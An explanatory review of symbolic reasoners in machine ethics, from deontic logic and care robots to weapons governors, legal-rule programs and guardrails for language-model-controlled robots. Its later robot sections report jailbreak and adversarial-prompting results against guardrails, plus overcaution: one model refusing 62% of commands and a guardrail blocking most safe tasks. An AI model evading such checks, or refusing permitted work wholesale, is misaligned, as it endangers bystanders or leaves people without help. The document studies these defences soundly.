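# Symbolic reasoning systems in morally sensitive uses: robots, automated decisions, testing and audit

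## How a symbolic reasoner reaches a decision

A symbolic reasoner is a program that derives conclusions from explicitly written facts and rules by fixed steps of inference. Machine ethics is the field that tries to build moral considerations into machines' decisions. Since the mid-2000s, its researchers have proposed symbolic reasoners for uses in which a bad decision can wrong somebody: care robots, hospital machines, weapons, and software that applies tax or immigration rules to a person's case. Few researchers work on this with formal logic. According to *Don't fear, the machine ethicists are here* (Scallan, 2026), Louise Dennis, programme chair of the Formal Ethical Agents and Robots workshop, held in Manchester in November 2026, recalled about five people at its first meeting and now describes a lively community drawn from several disciplines.

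### Facts, rules, inference and conclusion

A symbolic reasoner has four parts. The facts describe the case, such as that a person is a paramedic or that a reading is a heart rate. The rules are general and mostly take the form "if these conditions hold, then this follows". Inference is the procedure that applies rules to facts, and its most common step is to derive "Q" from "P" and "if P then Q". The conclusion is whatever the procedure has derived when it stops, for instance that the robot must not answer a question.

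A model that learns its behaviour from data, such as a large language model, contains no list like this. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model's outputs fit the examples, and its behaviour comes from all the numbers together. A programmer can change how a symbolic reasoner treats consent by editing the line about consent, but to change this in a learned model, a developer has to train it further or rewrite its instructions, then run tests to see what changed. The learned model has the large advantage that it can produce a sensible answer to a case nobody foresaw, while a symbolic reasoner can't answer where its programmers wrote no rule.

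### A worked example

A care-home robot might receive readings from residents' smartwatches. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a similar robot, which monitors heart rate, activity and glucose and can alert staff. The robot must not disclose health data without consent, but must inform a paramedic in an emergency.

Both the rule and the exception in that policy have real precedents. In a scenario from *Considerations for End-User Development in the Caregiving Domain* (2024), a resident asks a robot why her shower is late. The robot may not tell her that a neighbour has fallen, because US health-privacy law restricts the sharing of such information. For the exception, *ACTORS* (2013), a design for managing patients' consent, includes a written policy that gives an emergency team access to medical data when the condition "Emergency = TRUE"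 holds.

Suppose a man called Tom asks the robot for the heart rate of a resident called Rosa. The reasoner holds four facts:

- F1: The reading is health data about Rosa.
- F2: Rosa has not consented to its disclosure to Tom.
- F3: Tom is a paramedic attending Rosa.
- F4: Rosa is in an emergency.

It also holds two rules:

- R1: If a reading is health data about a person who has not consented to its disclosure to someone, the robot must not disclose it to them, unless R2 applies.
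- R2: If a person is in an emergency and someone is a paramedic attending that person, the robot must disclose the person's health data to them.

F3 and F4 satisfy the conditions of R2, and F1 establishes that the reading is the kind of data R2 covers, so the robot must disclose it to Tom. F1 and F2 also satisfy the conditions of R1, but R2 overrides R1 whenever R2 applies, so no prohibition follows and the robot tells Tom the heart rate.

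If F4 is deleted and nothing else changes, the list contains no emergency and no rule derives one. The program treats any statement it cannot find or derive as false, so R2, which applies only in an emergency, does not apply. F1 and F2 satisfy R1 and the exception is absent, so the robot must not tell Tom.

Both derivations are correct, but valid inference guarantees only that a conclusion follows from its premises, not that the premises are true. If Rosa is lying on the floor and F4 is missing because a sensor failed to register her fall, the robot withholds her heart rate from the paramedic beside her, even though every step of its reasoning is valid. Something similar happened in *Machina Pauliana* (2026), a test on Dutch insolvency law in which language models established the facts and a program computed the verdict. In one of ten cases, the models failed to find that a debtor knew a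 deal would harm creditors, so the program returned the wrong result.

Part of the harm in Rosa's case comes from the design choice to treat missing facts as false, which logicians call a closed-world reading. On an open-world reading, a missing fact is unknown, so the program could not determine whether R2 applies. It would return no verdict, and the robot would have to ask someone. That is safer when a nurse is nearby, but it leaves the robot without a decision if nobody is there to answer.

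### Obligation, permission and prohibition

"Must" and "must not" need a logic of their own, because ordinary logic deals only with what is the case. Deontic logic adds operators for what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. One operator is enough to define the rest, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out. Write O p for "it is obligatory that p" and ¬ for "not". Then:

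- p is permitted when its opposite is not obligatory: P p = ¬O¬p.
- p is forbidden when its opposite is obligatory: F p = O¬p.
- p is optional when neither p nor its opposite is obligatory: ¬O p and ¬O¬p.

Whether to start from obligation or permission is a matter of convenience. If we start from permission, we can define obligation as O p = ¬P¬p, meaning that an act is obligatory when omitting it is not permitted. On the traditional scheme, every act is exactly one of three things: obligatory, optional or forbidden. Obligatory and optional acts are both permitted.

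Let d stand for "the robot discloses the reading to Tom". From all four facts, the reasoner derives O d. Without the emergency, it derives O¬d, which is the same as F d. If R1 did not include the words "unless R2 applies", the reasoner would derive both O d and O¬d from the four facts. Standard deontic logic rules out that combination by the axiom O p → ¬O¬p, so its users have to settle conflicts between obligations before they can rely on its verdicts.

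Deontic logic also has no counterpart to the rule that whatever is necessarily true is true. O p does not imply p, because people and machines can violate obligations. Deriving O d therefore does not make a robot's loudspeaker play anything, and a further component has to act on the verdict.

### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

How much ethics a machine needs inside it is a separate question. The philosopher James Moor introduced the usual vocabulary for it in *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics* (2006), which distinguishes four kinds of agent. His later essay, *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, gives examples for general readers.

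An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Moor's examples include a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety. For example, a cash machine must pay out the right amount, though its program contains no rule about honesty. An explicit ethical agent identifies and processes ethical information about varied situations and works out what to do, including when principles conflict. A full ethical agent does this and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as a normal adult human does.

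Moor recommended aiming for explicit agents because he thought full agency was too ambitious for now and implicit agency not ambitious enough. Most of the field has followed him. *Computational Machine Ethics*, a survey by Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), focuses on explicit agents and compares them to a chess program, which represents the board, determines the legal moves and computes the next one. The care robot would be an implicit agent if its engineers had simply given it no means of transmitting health data. Because it has R1 and R2 in its memory and a procedure for applying them, it is an explicit agent, though a very limited one. Explicit agents need not be symbolic, however. Moor thought that old-fashioned programming might be the best way for a robot to acquire ethical knowledge, but he did not rule out neural networks and genetic algorithms.

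### The 2006 case for proof

Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) made the strongest early argument for using logic to make robots behave ethically. Their paper, *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, appeared in the same journal issue as Moor's. So that people could know in advance that a robot in a hospital or on a battlefield would behave well, they proposed letting it perform only actions that are provably permissible in a deontic logic chosen by people.

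Human overseers first choose an ethical code, which may be utilitarian, Kantian or a blend. The proposal does not recommend one over another. Specialists translate the code into formulas and add general truths about time, events and agents, along with local facts such as the hospital's floor plan. The robot may take a meaningful action only if there is a proof from all these formulas together that the action is at least permissible. If the automated methods give no verdict, the robot suspends its behaviour and people work out the answer using interactive proof software.

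The paper's example is set in an intensive care unit in an imagined 2020. One robot looks after a patient on life support and could switch it off to obtain organs for five people on waiting lists. Another looks after a patient in extreme pain and could delay a costly drug to save money. The paper compares four candidate codes. A harsh utilitarian code requires the first robot to end life support, and an extended version also requires the second to delay the drug. A common-sense code requires the second robot not to delay the drug, and its extended version also requires the first to keep life support running. A prover then checks whether each code guarantees the best outcome, in which both patients are properly cared for. Only the extended common-sense code does. The shorter version fails because it places no obligation on the first robot. A prover would detect this kind of gap even in a long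 document, where a reader could miss it.

The argument contains three promises, and they do not stand or fall together.

Consistency means that the robots' conduct always agrees with their code. They take only permissible actions and perform every relevant obligatory one, subject to ties and conflicts. This is worth having, but the overseers choose the code, and the method would enforce the harsh utilitarian code just as strictly. The intensive-care proof also assumes that the robots carry out their stringent obligations. It therefore shows what a code implies if the robots comply, but not whether their motors and control software will make them comply.

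Engineers can trust software inductively, because it has passed many tests, or deductively, because someone has proved that it will behave as expected. Proof promises a better basis for trust. Bringsjord and colleagues point out that software can succeed many times and still fail on the next case. A proof covers every case that satisfies its premises. But in the care home, one of those premises is "Rosa is in an emergency", which comes from a fall detector that can only be trusted inductively. Proof therefore reduces how much engineers have to rely on tests, but does not eliminate that reliance.

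The paper promises inspectable reasons, meaning that overseers will be able to read, in ordinary English, why an action was permissible. It therefore requires natural deduction, which proceeds as people do, by making a supposition and seeing what follows from it. Many automated provers instead use resolution, whose proofs the paper describes as generally "impenetrable to human beings". Evidently, being symbolic is not enough to make a program readable. The paper reports no trial in which a nurse or doctor read one of the proofs.

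The paper named three problems with its own approach. First, when people breach their duties, standard deontic logic can yield a contradiction from an ordinary hospital situation. Second, proof search may be slow, though the paper expected no more than about four million formulas and considered that manageable. Third, if nobody can formulate an ethical code for the robot, the approach is "impotent", and in that case the paper advised against deploying robots in life-or-death situations.

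### Why most recent proposals are hybrids

Most proposals from 2025 and 2026 are hybrid systems, in which a learned model supplies facts, rules or plans and a symbolic reasoner draws or checks the conclusions. One reason is that hand-written rules handle perception poorly. A care robot needs a camera and learned software to recognise residents or determine that one has fallen, as *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) notes. Another reason, which Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) give in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, is that a purely rule-based system needs a rule set that captures the full moral complexity of its setting from the start, which is hardly possible for general-purpose AI. Learned systems adapt but lack transparency. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*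 (2026) describes much the same problems for robot arms.

Jahn and colleagues propose GRACE, a design that puts a symbolic module around a learned agent. The module derives which types of action are permissible, the agent picks a concrete action, and a guard blocks it if it fits none of those types. Their example is a therapy chatbot whose rules protect private data. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is private, so the rule prevents the chatbot from getting help. A human adviser objects that it should have reported a foreseeable harm, and the module gains a new rule with priority over the privacy rule. This creates an exception like the care robot's, but only after a failure. When the patient adds that nobody should intervene, the priorities no longer determine whether to report the danger or respect his wish. The learned agent makes that choice,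 so the hardest moral decision in the example is made outside the symbolic module. GRACE has two proof-of-concept implementations so far, but Jahn and colleagues have not yet evaluated the full version.

Language models now reason well enough to raise the question of whether the symbolic part is still needed. The evidence on accuracy is mixed. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) gave models tax, immigration, housing and airline rules and compared their direct answers with the results of programs they wrote in the logic language Prolog for a solver to run. On hard airline cases, OpenAI's o3 scored 38% directly and 91% through Prolog when it had worked examples to follow. On hard yes-or-no tax questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70 out of 100 directly and no more than 44 through Prolog. Neither method was more accurate on every task, though the samples were small and the margins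 of error wide.

A follow-up, *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026), further weakens the case for a solver. It let models search the statute as a file and run ordinary code, with no symbolic reasoner. GPT-5.2's score on hard tax calculations rose from 30% to 60% with its reasoning effort set to none, but weaker open models got worse with the same tools. Stronger models have since replaced GPT-5.2.

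Other evidence favors using a symbolic reasoner. *RuleWeaver* (2026) found models weakest where a rule's application depends on an exception, as it does in R1, though the test switched off reasoning modes where it could. In *Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026), language models proposed the steps of a proof and a theorem prover checked each one. When a model answered "uncertain", the prover tried to settle the question from the premises and the steps that had passed. This beat the strongest rival method by 5.3 and 4.9 points on the two hardest of four logic benchmarks, and it corrected 326 answers while making 19 correct ones wrong. Most of the models were small and fast, so the gain may shrink with the best models. On present evidence, a designer who wants a symbolic reasoner only for a higher score could lose that advantage within a year.

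The better argument for symbolic reasoners concerns the reasons they give. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) put six classic moral dilemmas to 13 language models. For most models the stated justification and the chosen action broadly matched, but some regularly argued from high principle and then chose an action that fitted a more conventional kind of reasoning. Other language models did the scoring. The gap was smallest in the largest reasoning models, so the finding may not last either. A more durable difference is that a language model's explanation is another output, which may or may not reflect what produced the answer, while a symbolic reasoner's derivation is the computation that produced the verdict. Anyone who reads that R2 failed because there was no emergency knows which fact would reverse the decision, and can dispute that fact or the rule.

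In a hybrid system, this holds only once the facts have entered the reasoner. *CPUNeSy* (2026), which tests a hybrid on legal and medical tasks, warns that the model can misread a contract or a clinical note even when the inference that follows passes verification.

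## Proposed uses in robots and vehicles

Researchers have proposed symbolic reasoners for firefighting drones, weapons, unmanned aircraft, cars, and robots that help people at home. Most recently, they have proposed them for robots that take their plans from a language model. The published work consists of designs, simulations and laboratory prototypes, and none of the studies below reports a system in routine service.

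### Care robots and firefighting drones

In care, the reasoner mostly decides questions of everyday conduct. Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a user who asks a robot to open the curtains. The robot should open them unless the user is undressed, in which case it should refuse and explain why. If the user is also very distressed, it should give a warning and open the curtains anyway. Researchers call these SLEEC rules. They are machine-checkable and express social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms for one system. A condition that suspends a rule or replaces its response, such as "the user is undressed", is called a defeater.

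Casadei and colleagues write a separate version of the robot's curtain routine for each defeater, and the software runs the version that fits the situation. They implemented the method for ROS, a common software framework for robots. They report no trial and note that few researchers have put SLEEC rules into working robots.

The rehabilitation robot in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* is further along in development. Its developers ran nine rules on 750 simulated situations, and the software chose the expected response every time. It took 76.1 milliseconds on average and 104 at most. Running the rules took only about 1.7 milliseconds, and the surrounding software and network used the rest. A small wheeled TurtleBot stood in for the care robot in these tests, and the developers also built a proof of concept on a humanoid called ARI. Because the test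 program supplied the situations directly, the results show that the software follows its rules, but not whether a robot can tell that a patient is tired or in pain.

In *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) discuss two more cases, a robot that helps people dress and a firefighting drone. The dressing robot's reasoner would decide how to respond to the user's condition while the robot is touching them. Such robots may have to infer distress from heart rate, facial expression and tone of voice.

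The drone looks for a fire at a warehouse, reports its position and sprays water until the fire brigade arrives. Its reasoner decides how to treat bystanders and firefighters. One sample rule requires the drone to sound an alarm within two seconds if its camera starts recording with a person nearby, and to fly home if it can't. Another lets it film without restriction when the temperature is above 35°C, because such heat suggests a fire. On a hot summer afternoon, that rule would remove a bystander's protection even if nothing were burning. Both cases are at the design stage. Getir Yaman and colleagues checked models of the robots' software against the rules.

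### Aircraft and cars

Pilots follow right-of-way rules. For example, when two aircraft approach head-on, both turn right. An autonomous aircraft would need to apply these rules and, in an emergency, decide which one to break. Its choice affects people in other aircraft and on the ground. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) describes how researchers applied model checking, an automatic search through every state of a model, to such an aircraft. Model checking can prove that the aircraft always chooses the action that raises the least ethical concern, but the proof assumes that the ranking of concerns and the sensor readings are correct.

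Traffic rules for cars already exist, but they were written for people. Britain's Highway Code uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for advice that a court may still take into account. Standard deontic logic has only one strength of obligation, so a machine-readable version of the Code needs a second operator or a system of priorities.

Exceptions to road rules are harder for a program to apply. For example, a driver must not cross double white lines when the nearer line is solid, but may do so to overtake a cyclist travelling at 10 mph or less if crossing is necessary and the road is clear. A program can compare the cyclist's speed with 10 mph, but someone has to decide how many metres of empty road count as "clear". The result also depends on accurate measurement. If the car's sensors measure a cyclist's speed as 9 mph when it is 11, the reasoner will permit an illegal manoeuvre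 towards oncoming traffic.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) used deontic logic to verify whether a car's decision software meets its obligations. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* says this line of work offers strong guarantees but may scale badly and make little use of context. Driverless taxis already carry passengers and have to obey traffic law. Engineers can build compliance into the driving software without an explicit reasoner, which would make the car an implicit agent in Moor's sense.

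### Action filters and the dispute over weapons

The simplest way for a verdict to control a machine is through an action filter, which allows, changes or blocks each action that the robot's ordinary control software proposes. The filter gathers the relevant facts, tests them against each prohibition and obligation, and passes the action to the motors only if it passes every test.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin built the best-known example, for weapons, and called it an ethical governor. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), researchers generally regard it as the first implementation of ethical machine reasoning. Arkin explained how it works in an interview, Robohub's *Technical challenges in machine ethics* (2017). The governor sits at the end of the control system and sets one variable, permission to fire. A person decides beforehand how important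 the target is militarily. The governor then denies permission in any of these cases:

- The aircraft is outside its designated kill zone.
- The target is a civilian or has surrendered.
- The strike would damage cultural property, such as a mosque or church.
- The estimated collateral damage exceeds the acceptable limit for that target.

If a strike does more damage than estimated, another component lowers the probability that the robot will fire again in similar circumstances, eventually to the point where the robot engages no targets. Arkin generally kept machine learning out of the military version because he feared that a robot in the field would start to generalise its targets.

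The case for constraining military robots with rules is partly that soldiers can become violent without inhibition under the stress of combat. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes Arkin's aim as a robot that acts more ethically than soldiers do. Hard constraints also suit cases in which a single breach is extremely harmful, and the robot can report which constraint stopped it. Arkin wanted the system used only in narrow operations, such as clearing a building or countering snipers, and in high-intensity war between states rather than counter-insurgency. He didn't propose to encode all the laws of war.

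Critics reply that the two central principles of the law of war are hard to translate into constraints. Distinction requires an attacker to tell combatants from civilians, and proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the military advantage. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* concludes that no known governor could infer whether a response is proportionate. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* asks how anyone could ensure that a robot classifies people correctly when fighters wear no uniform, though it adds that humans also find this extremely hard.

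Arkin's restrictions partly address the objection about distinction, because they exclude many of the wars in which fighters look like civilians. They help less with proportionality. The governor compares a damage estimate with a limit that a person set in advance, so human judgment is still involved, but it comes earlier and with less information. For example, if the enemy unit that made a target important has since withdrawn, the limit is too high, and the comparison doesn't show this.

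*Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014) makes the opposite criticism, that because the governor only restrains, it could block a wide range of legitimate attacks and make the weapon useless to an army. There is no field evidence for or against either criticism. Arkin demonstrated the governor in simulation, did not intend it for field use, and ended the project around 2010.

A later version of the governor was designed for health care. Early Parkinson's disease can stiffen a patient's face, and the loss of expression can damage the relationship with a caregiver. The governor follows rules from occupational therapy guides instead of the laws of war, and it intervenes when, for example, the patient or caregiver starts to shout. In 2017 Arkin's group was testing it with people aged 50 or over but had not yet tried it with Parkinson's patients.

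*Mechanical Conscience* (2026) notes that all such designs judge single actions or short plans, so a series of slightly bad actions can pass one by one. It proposes keeping a running total of a robot's deviations from acceptable behaviour.

### Action filters in 2026

*A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* applies the idea to a robot arm. A small language model reads a description of the task and outputs p, the probability that the task is unsafe. The filter then computes a risk score:

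R = 0.6 p + 0.2 (1 − m) + 0.2 V

Here m is the probability of the more likely class, safe or unsafe, and V is the variance of the two probabilities. If R reaches a threshold, the arm moves to a safe pose instead of doing the task.

The symbolic part of this system is a single comparison. With only two classes, m and V both depend on p, and R rises whenever p does, so a threshold on R blocks exactly the tasks that some threshold on p would block.

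The model correctly classified about 73% of validation examples from a collection of everyday moral descriptions. It classified 419 of 1,285 unacceptable cases, roughly a third, as acceptable. The robot tests used simulated task descriptions and no camera, so "put the knife on the table" would get the same score whether or not a child's hand was there. The paper reports no figure for the delay, despite its title.

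*Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) reports a test on a physical robot. An operator remotely controls a humanoid's arm at an electrical panel, and a filter has to keep the right switch within reach while stopping movement towards the wrong one. In each of 12 attempts, the operator worked the right switch and then deliberately approached the wrong one. Filtering and sending a command took between 5.5 and 5.7 milliseconds on average, and 22.2 at most. The speed is partly explained by the filter's constraints, which are geometric and don't require it to establish what a person wants or has consented to.

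A filter can also change an action. *CSF* (2026) describes one for a humanoid robot that receives commands to punch or kick. If the command names a person, or the camera detects a person near the named object, the filter redirects the blow. If only the object is there, the robot strikes it. Each filter call takes 0.3 to 1.2 milliseconds on a powerful graphics card. The developers have tried the system on a real Unitree G1 robot.

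In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) chose a much simpler rule for a robot that inspects nuclear sites: it must stop immediately if an obstacle is within 5 centimetres. Because the program that enforces this rule runs independently of the navigation software, it is small enough to verify formally. They tested the robot in simulation and in a laboratory.

### Simulating outcomes and ranking them

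An action filter evaluates the actions a robot proposes. Another design, which its developers call a consequence engine, simulates each action open to the robot, including the likely movements of people nearby. It then scores the predicted harm to the people and the robot, and selects the action with the best score.

Suppose that Rosa, the care-home resident, is walking towards an open stairwell while the robot delivers towels. The robot could carry on, call out or move into her path. Rosa is hard of hearing, so the simulation predicts a fall if the robot carries on, a probable fall if it calls out, and a dent in its casing if it moves into her path. If harm to people outranks harm to the robot, the robot moves. A filter that contained only prohibitions would have let it carry on, because no rule forbids delivering towels.

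*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) studies an engine of this kind on e-pucks, small wheeled robots, some of which stood in for humans. When two of these stand-ins were in danger, the robot sometimes could not reach both in time. The experiments in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016) used two Nao humanoids, one of them standing in for a human, in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres. Overhead cameras tracked both robots 30 times a second. An "ethical layer" predicted the outcome of each option, checked it against ethical rules, and prevented or enforced an action.

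These are laboratory prototypes, and the engine had unusually good information about where everyone was. A care home has no overhead tracking system, and residents are less predictable than robots. The robot's choice also depends entirely on the scoring. Software that can predict harm can also be set to choose actions that cause it, and the Nao paper showed that a modified version of the same robot would compete with the human or act aggressively.

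### Repairing a plan for a robot directed by a language model

Some rules concern order and time. Turning on a stove is harmless if the robot turns it off again, so checking each action in isolation can't show whether a plan is safe. Temporal logic expresses such rules with operators over the steps of a plan. G p means p holds at every step, and F p means p holds now or at some later step.

In plan repair, a planner writes a list of steps and a verifier checks it against the rules. If the plan breaks a rule, the verifier reports the violation and the planner revises the list. *SLoSa* (2026) does this with a small language model that plans how a desktop robot arm should stack blocks, and the arm receives only plans the verifier has accepted. One plan satisfied every rule but failed physically because of the arm's limited precision.

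Plan checking matters most for robots directed by language models, because the model may produce a harmful plan on request or by mistake. The reasoner decides whether the plan may run, which affects bystanders as well as users. The model itself can't be relied on to refuse harmful plans. *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, an October 2026 study of a home robot arm controlled by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, proposes asking the same model a yes-or-no safety question before any movement and evaluates this check on images from 15 robot trials.

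#### RoboGuard

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) introduced RoboGuard. Its designers give it general rules, such as "do not physically harm anyone". While the robot works, a separate language model reads these rules together with a map of objects and places, and writes specific formulas. If the map shows a person, it might write G ¬goto(person), meaning the robot must never drive to that person. RoboGuard translates the robot's plan into the same notation and runs it through an automaton, a small state machine built from the formulas. If the plan ends in an accepting state, the robot may carry it out. Otherwise, RoboGuard returns the safety specification in place of the plan, a cruder remedy than repairing the faulty step.

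The automaton enforces the formulas reliably, so most of the risk lies in how the language model writes them. In one example from the paper, the model writes that a robot entering a doorway "must leave immediately". But its formula uses F, which requires only that the robot leave at some point, so the robot could block the door for an hour and still comply.

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard on a robot that maps and navigates buildings, with GPT-4o as the planner. They used 70 harmful instructions in simulations of a laboratory, an office floor and an office park. Under adversarial prompting, RoboGuard reduced the rate at which the robot executed unsafe plans from 92.3% to 2.3%. The rate was 5.2% when the adversary could see the guardrail's internal state. The robot still completed all ten safe tasks. On a real Clearpath Jackal, a wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 harmful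 instructions, again with no loss on ten safe tasks. Ten tasks are too few to rule out a moderate rate of wrongful refusals.

RoboGuard also needs an accurate map. In one trial, somebody told the robot to find a person and collide with them. At first the map contained no people, so RoboGuard had no rule against the collision and the robot explored freely. Once the robot detected a person, RoboGuard generated the rule and blocked the approach.

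#### RoboSafe

*RoboSafe* (2025) covers household tasks. Before each action, a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, writes short logical tests for the current scene, such as whether there is a fork in the microwave. Ordinary code then runs these tests. Other tests check recent steps. If the robot has left a stove on too long, for example, RoboSafe inserts a step to turn it off.

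In a household simulator, three robot agents built on GPT-4o carried out 84.11% of hazardous instructions without protection and 4.78% with the RoboSafe guardrail. ThinkSafe, the strongest of four rival guardrails, allowed 7.56% but cut success on safe tasks to 24.11%. RoboSafe kept that success rate at 89%, a loss of 7.22 percentage points. It did much less well on long tasks with rules about order, where the share of safe plans rose from 10% to 36.67% and most plans still broke a rule or failed. The only physical tests were two tasks on a small robot arm, which stopped before swinging a knife and before dropping a block on a figure lying below.

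#### Outside tests

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested RoboGuard and RoboSafe in the same household simulator, under adversarial prompting. Without a guardrail, 47.74% of harmful instructions succeeded. RoboGuard reduced this to 23.85% and RoboSafe to 5.75%. RoboSafe also stopped 91% of safe instructions, and completion of safe tasks fell from 64.77% to 11.33%.

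That is hard to reconcile with the 89% in RoboSafe's own evaluation, which drew on the same benchmark. The robot agents differed, and Wang and colleagues' planner wrote out whole sequences of low-level actions, so part of the gap may come from how well RoboSafe fits a particular agent. The move from navigating offices to handling household objects is a plausible cause of RoboGuard's weaker result. AgentSpec, which uses only hand-written rules, barely affected safe tasks, but 35.55% of harmful instructions still succeeded.

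Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, also found that RoboGuard performed poorly outside its original setting. On their set of 230 commands, it accepted 39% of the unsafe ones. Their own system, SafeGate, accepted none of the unsafe commands and 92.8% of the safe ones. SafeGate can also defer to a person when information is missing, such as what a bottle contains, but it did so for only 28.3% of the ambiguous commands. SafeGate's developers made the comparison themselves, and their results on a real robot are only qualitative.

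On this evidence, plan checking can prevent a large share of harmful actions, but the published percentages don't carry over to other robots or tasks. A buyer would need to repeat the test on the actual robot, with many more than ten safe tasks.

### Late verdicts

A robot moving at one metre per second travels about 8 centimetres during the rehabilitation robot's average delay of 76 milliseconds. In early trials for *LEASH* (2026), the general-purpose model GPT-6 Luna took roughly 20 seconds for each safety check, long enough for the same robot to travel 20 metres, and a task needed ten or more checks. LEASH therefore uses a faster model that returns only a score or a choice. In Wang and colleagues' tests, RoboGuard added 7.59 seconds to each episode and RoboSafe added 22.81, while AgentSpec's written rules added almost no time. The delay comes from the language model that prepares the inputs,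 since the logic itself runs quickly.

Designers respond by splitting the work. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes a slow loop that interprets the scene and sets limits about once a second, and a fast loop that enforces those limits about 100 times a second. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) reports that, in a similar division, choosing a good action typically takes 590 milliseconds on the robot and the safety check takes 14. The fast loop does not interpret the scene, so if a child runs in just after the slow loop has finished, the robot works with the old limits until the next update, unless a simpler distance rule stops it.

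### No permitted action, and refusals that do harm

Rules can also conflict, leaving a machine with no permitted action. Getir Yaman and colleagues require the firefighting drone to fly home if it can't sound its alarm in time. They also give a sample rule that forbids it to fly home for five minutes after an alarm, because its operators may be standing there. Suppose the alarm sounds and then breaks, and a minute later the camera restarts near a bystander. The drone can't sound the alarm, so one rule requires it to fly home and the other forbids it. Software can detect such conflicts before deployment, but only among the rules and events that its developers have modelled.

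Most designs respond to problems by stopping. In the electrical-switching trials, the filter's geometry check rejected the arm's position for 3,069 control cycles in a row, and the arm held still until the operator requested a manual return. SafeGate halts at any violation and then rejects every later action. In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), a humanoid stayed still when someone disconnected its camera, as its designers intended. Stopping is sensible for a robot walking towards a person, but dangerous for one that is holding a person up or blocking a fire exit. The autonomous aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its designers gave it a ranking of bad options instead of a veto.

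Safety scores can hide the harm of refusal. In the same humanoid study, one language model avoided breaking any safety rules in simulation by refusing 62% of commands. If the command is to fetch an inhaler or call a nurse, refusal may be the worst response, yet a test that counts only forbidden actions would record it as a success. *When Robots Say No* (2025) includes a better kind of refusal among its responses for people to rate. In that example, a supervisor orders a robot to carry an overloaded crate, and the robot declines but offers to bring a dolly. To make that offer, a reasoner needs to know why the supervisor wanted the crate moved and which permitted action would achieve that purpose, in addition to having a rule against heavy loads.

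## Proposed uses in decisions about people

Decisions about people's entitlements are an obvious use for a symbolic reasoner, and one of the oldest. A tax office or benefits agency starts with rules that a legislature has already passed, and it usually gets its facts from a form instead of a camera, whereas the designers of a care robot have to write most of its rules themselves. Computer programs already calculate taxes and benefits for whole populations, but most are conventional software that leaves the legal rules implicit in the code. The proposals below would make those rules explicit.

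### Immigration and the British Nationality Act

Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, translated a large part of Britain's 1981 citizenship law into Prolog. They chose this Act partly because it was fairly self-contained and there were no court decisions on it when they wrote the program in 1983. The Act's first clause makes a person born in the United Kingdom a citizen if, at the time of birth, either parent is a citizen or settled there. In Prolog this becomes a rule with one conclusion and a list of conditions, and its wording is close enough to the Act's that a reader can compare the two.

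The user asks whether a named person is a citizen on a given date. The program works backwards from the conclusion that the person is a citizen to the conditions for it, and prompts the user for any fact it can't derive. In the published example, these facts are when and where Peter was born, who his father is and what status the father had. The program then reports that Peter is a citizen and cites the section that makes him one. The user can type "why" to see what a question is for, or "how" to see the rules behind an answer.

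The program is advisory, and an official would still have to judge conditions the Act leaves vague, such as "good character", because the program assumes that they hold. It returns a qualified answer, such as that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. Sergot and colleagues never meant to build a full working system and tried the program on only a limited number of real and invented people. In January 1984 they demonstrated it to Home Office officials who had helped draft the Act. The officials observed, among other things, that such a program could also help people draft rules.

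The rule on abandoned babies caused the most instructive problem. The Act presumes that a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom was born there to a qualifying parent, "unless the contrary is shown". A first version of the rule granted citizenship unless the program could show that the baby was *not* born to a qualifying parent. But Prolog, like the care robot's reasoner, treats whatever it can't show as false. When nobody knows who the parents are, the program can't show that either of them qualified, so it treats the contrary as shown and refuses citizenship to a child the clause is meant to protect.

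Sergot and colleagues fixed this by defining "the contrary" as a positive finding that both parents are known and neither qualifies. If either parent is unknown, the presumption stands. They also noticed that the program would have to withdraw the baby's citizenship if both parents were later identified and neither qualified, a possibility the Act did not provide for.

### Tax and benefits: a rule, its exceptions and their priority

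According to *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code*, by Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko, the French tax authority calculates income tax from each person's return with its own program, written in a custom programming language that dates from 1990. In practice, the calculated amount stands unless the taxpayer disputes it. A benefits program works in much the same way, calculating a monthly payment from a family's income, address and children.

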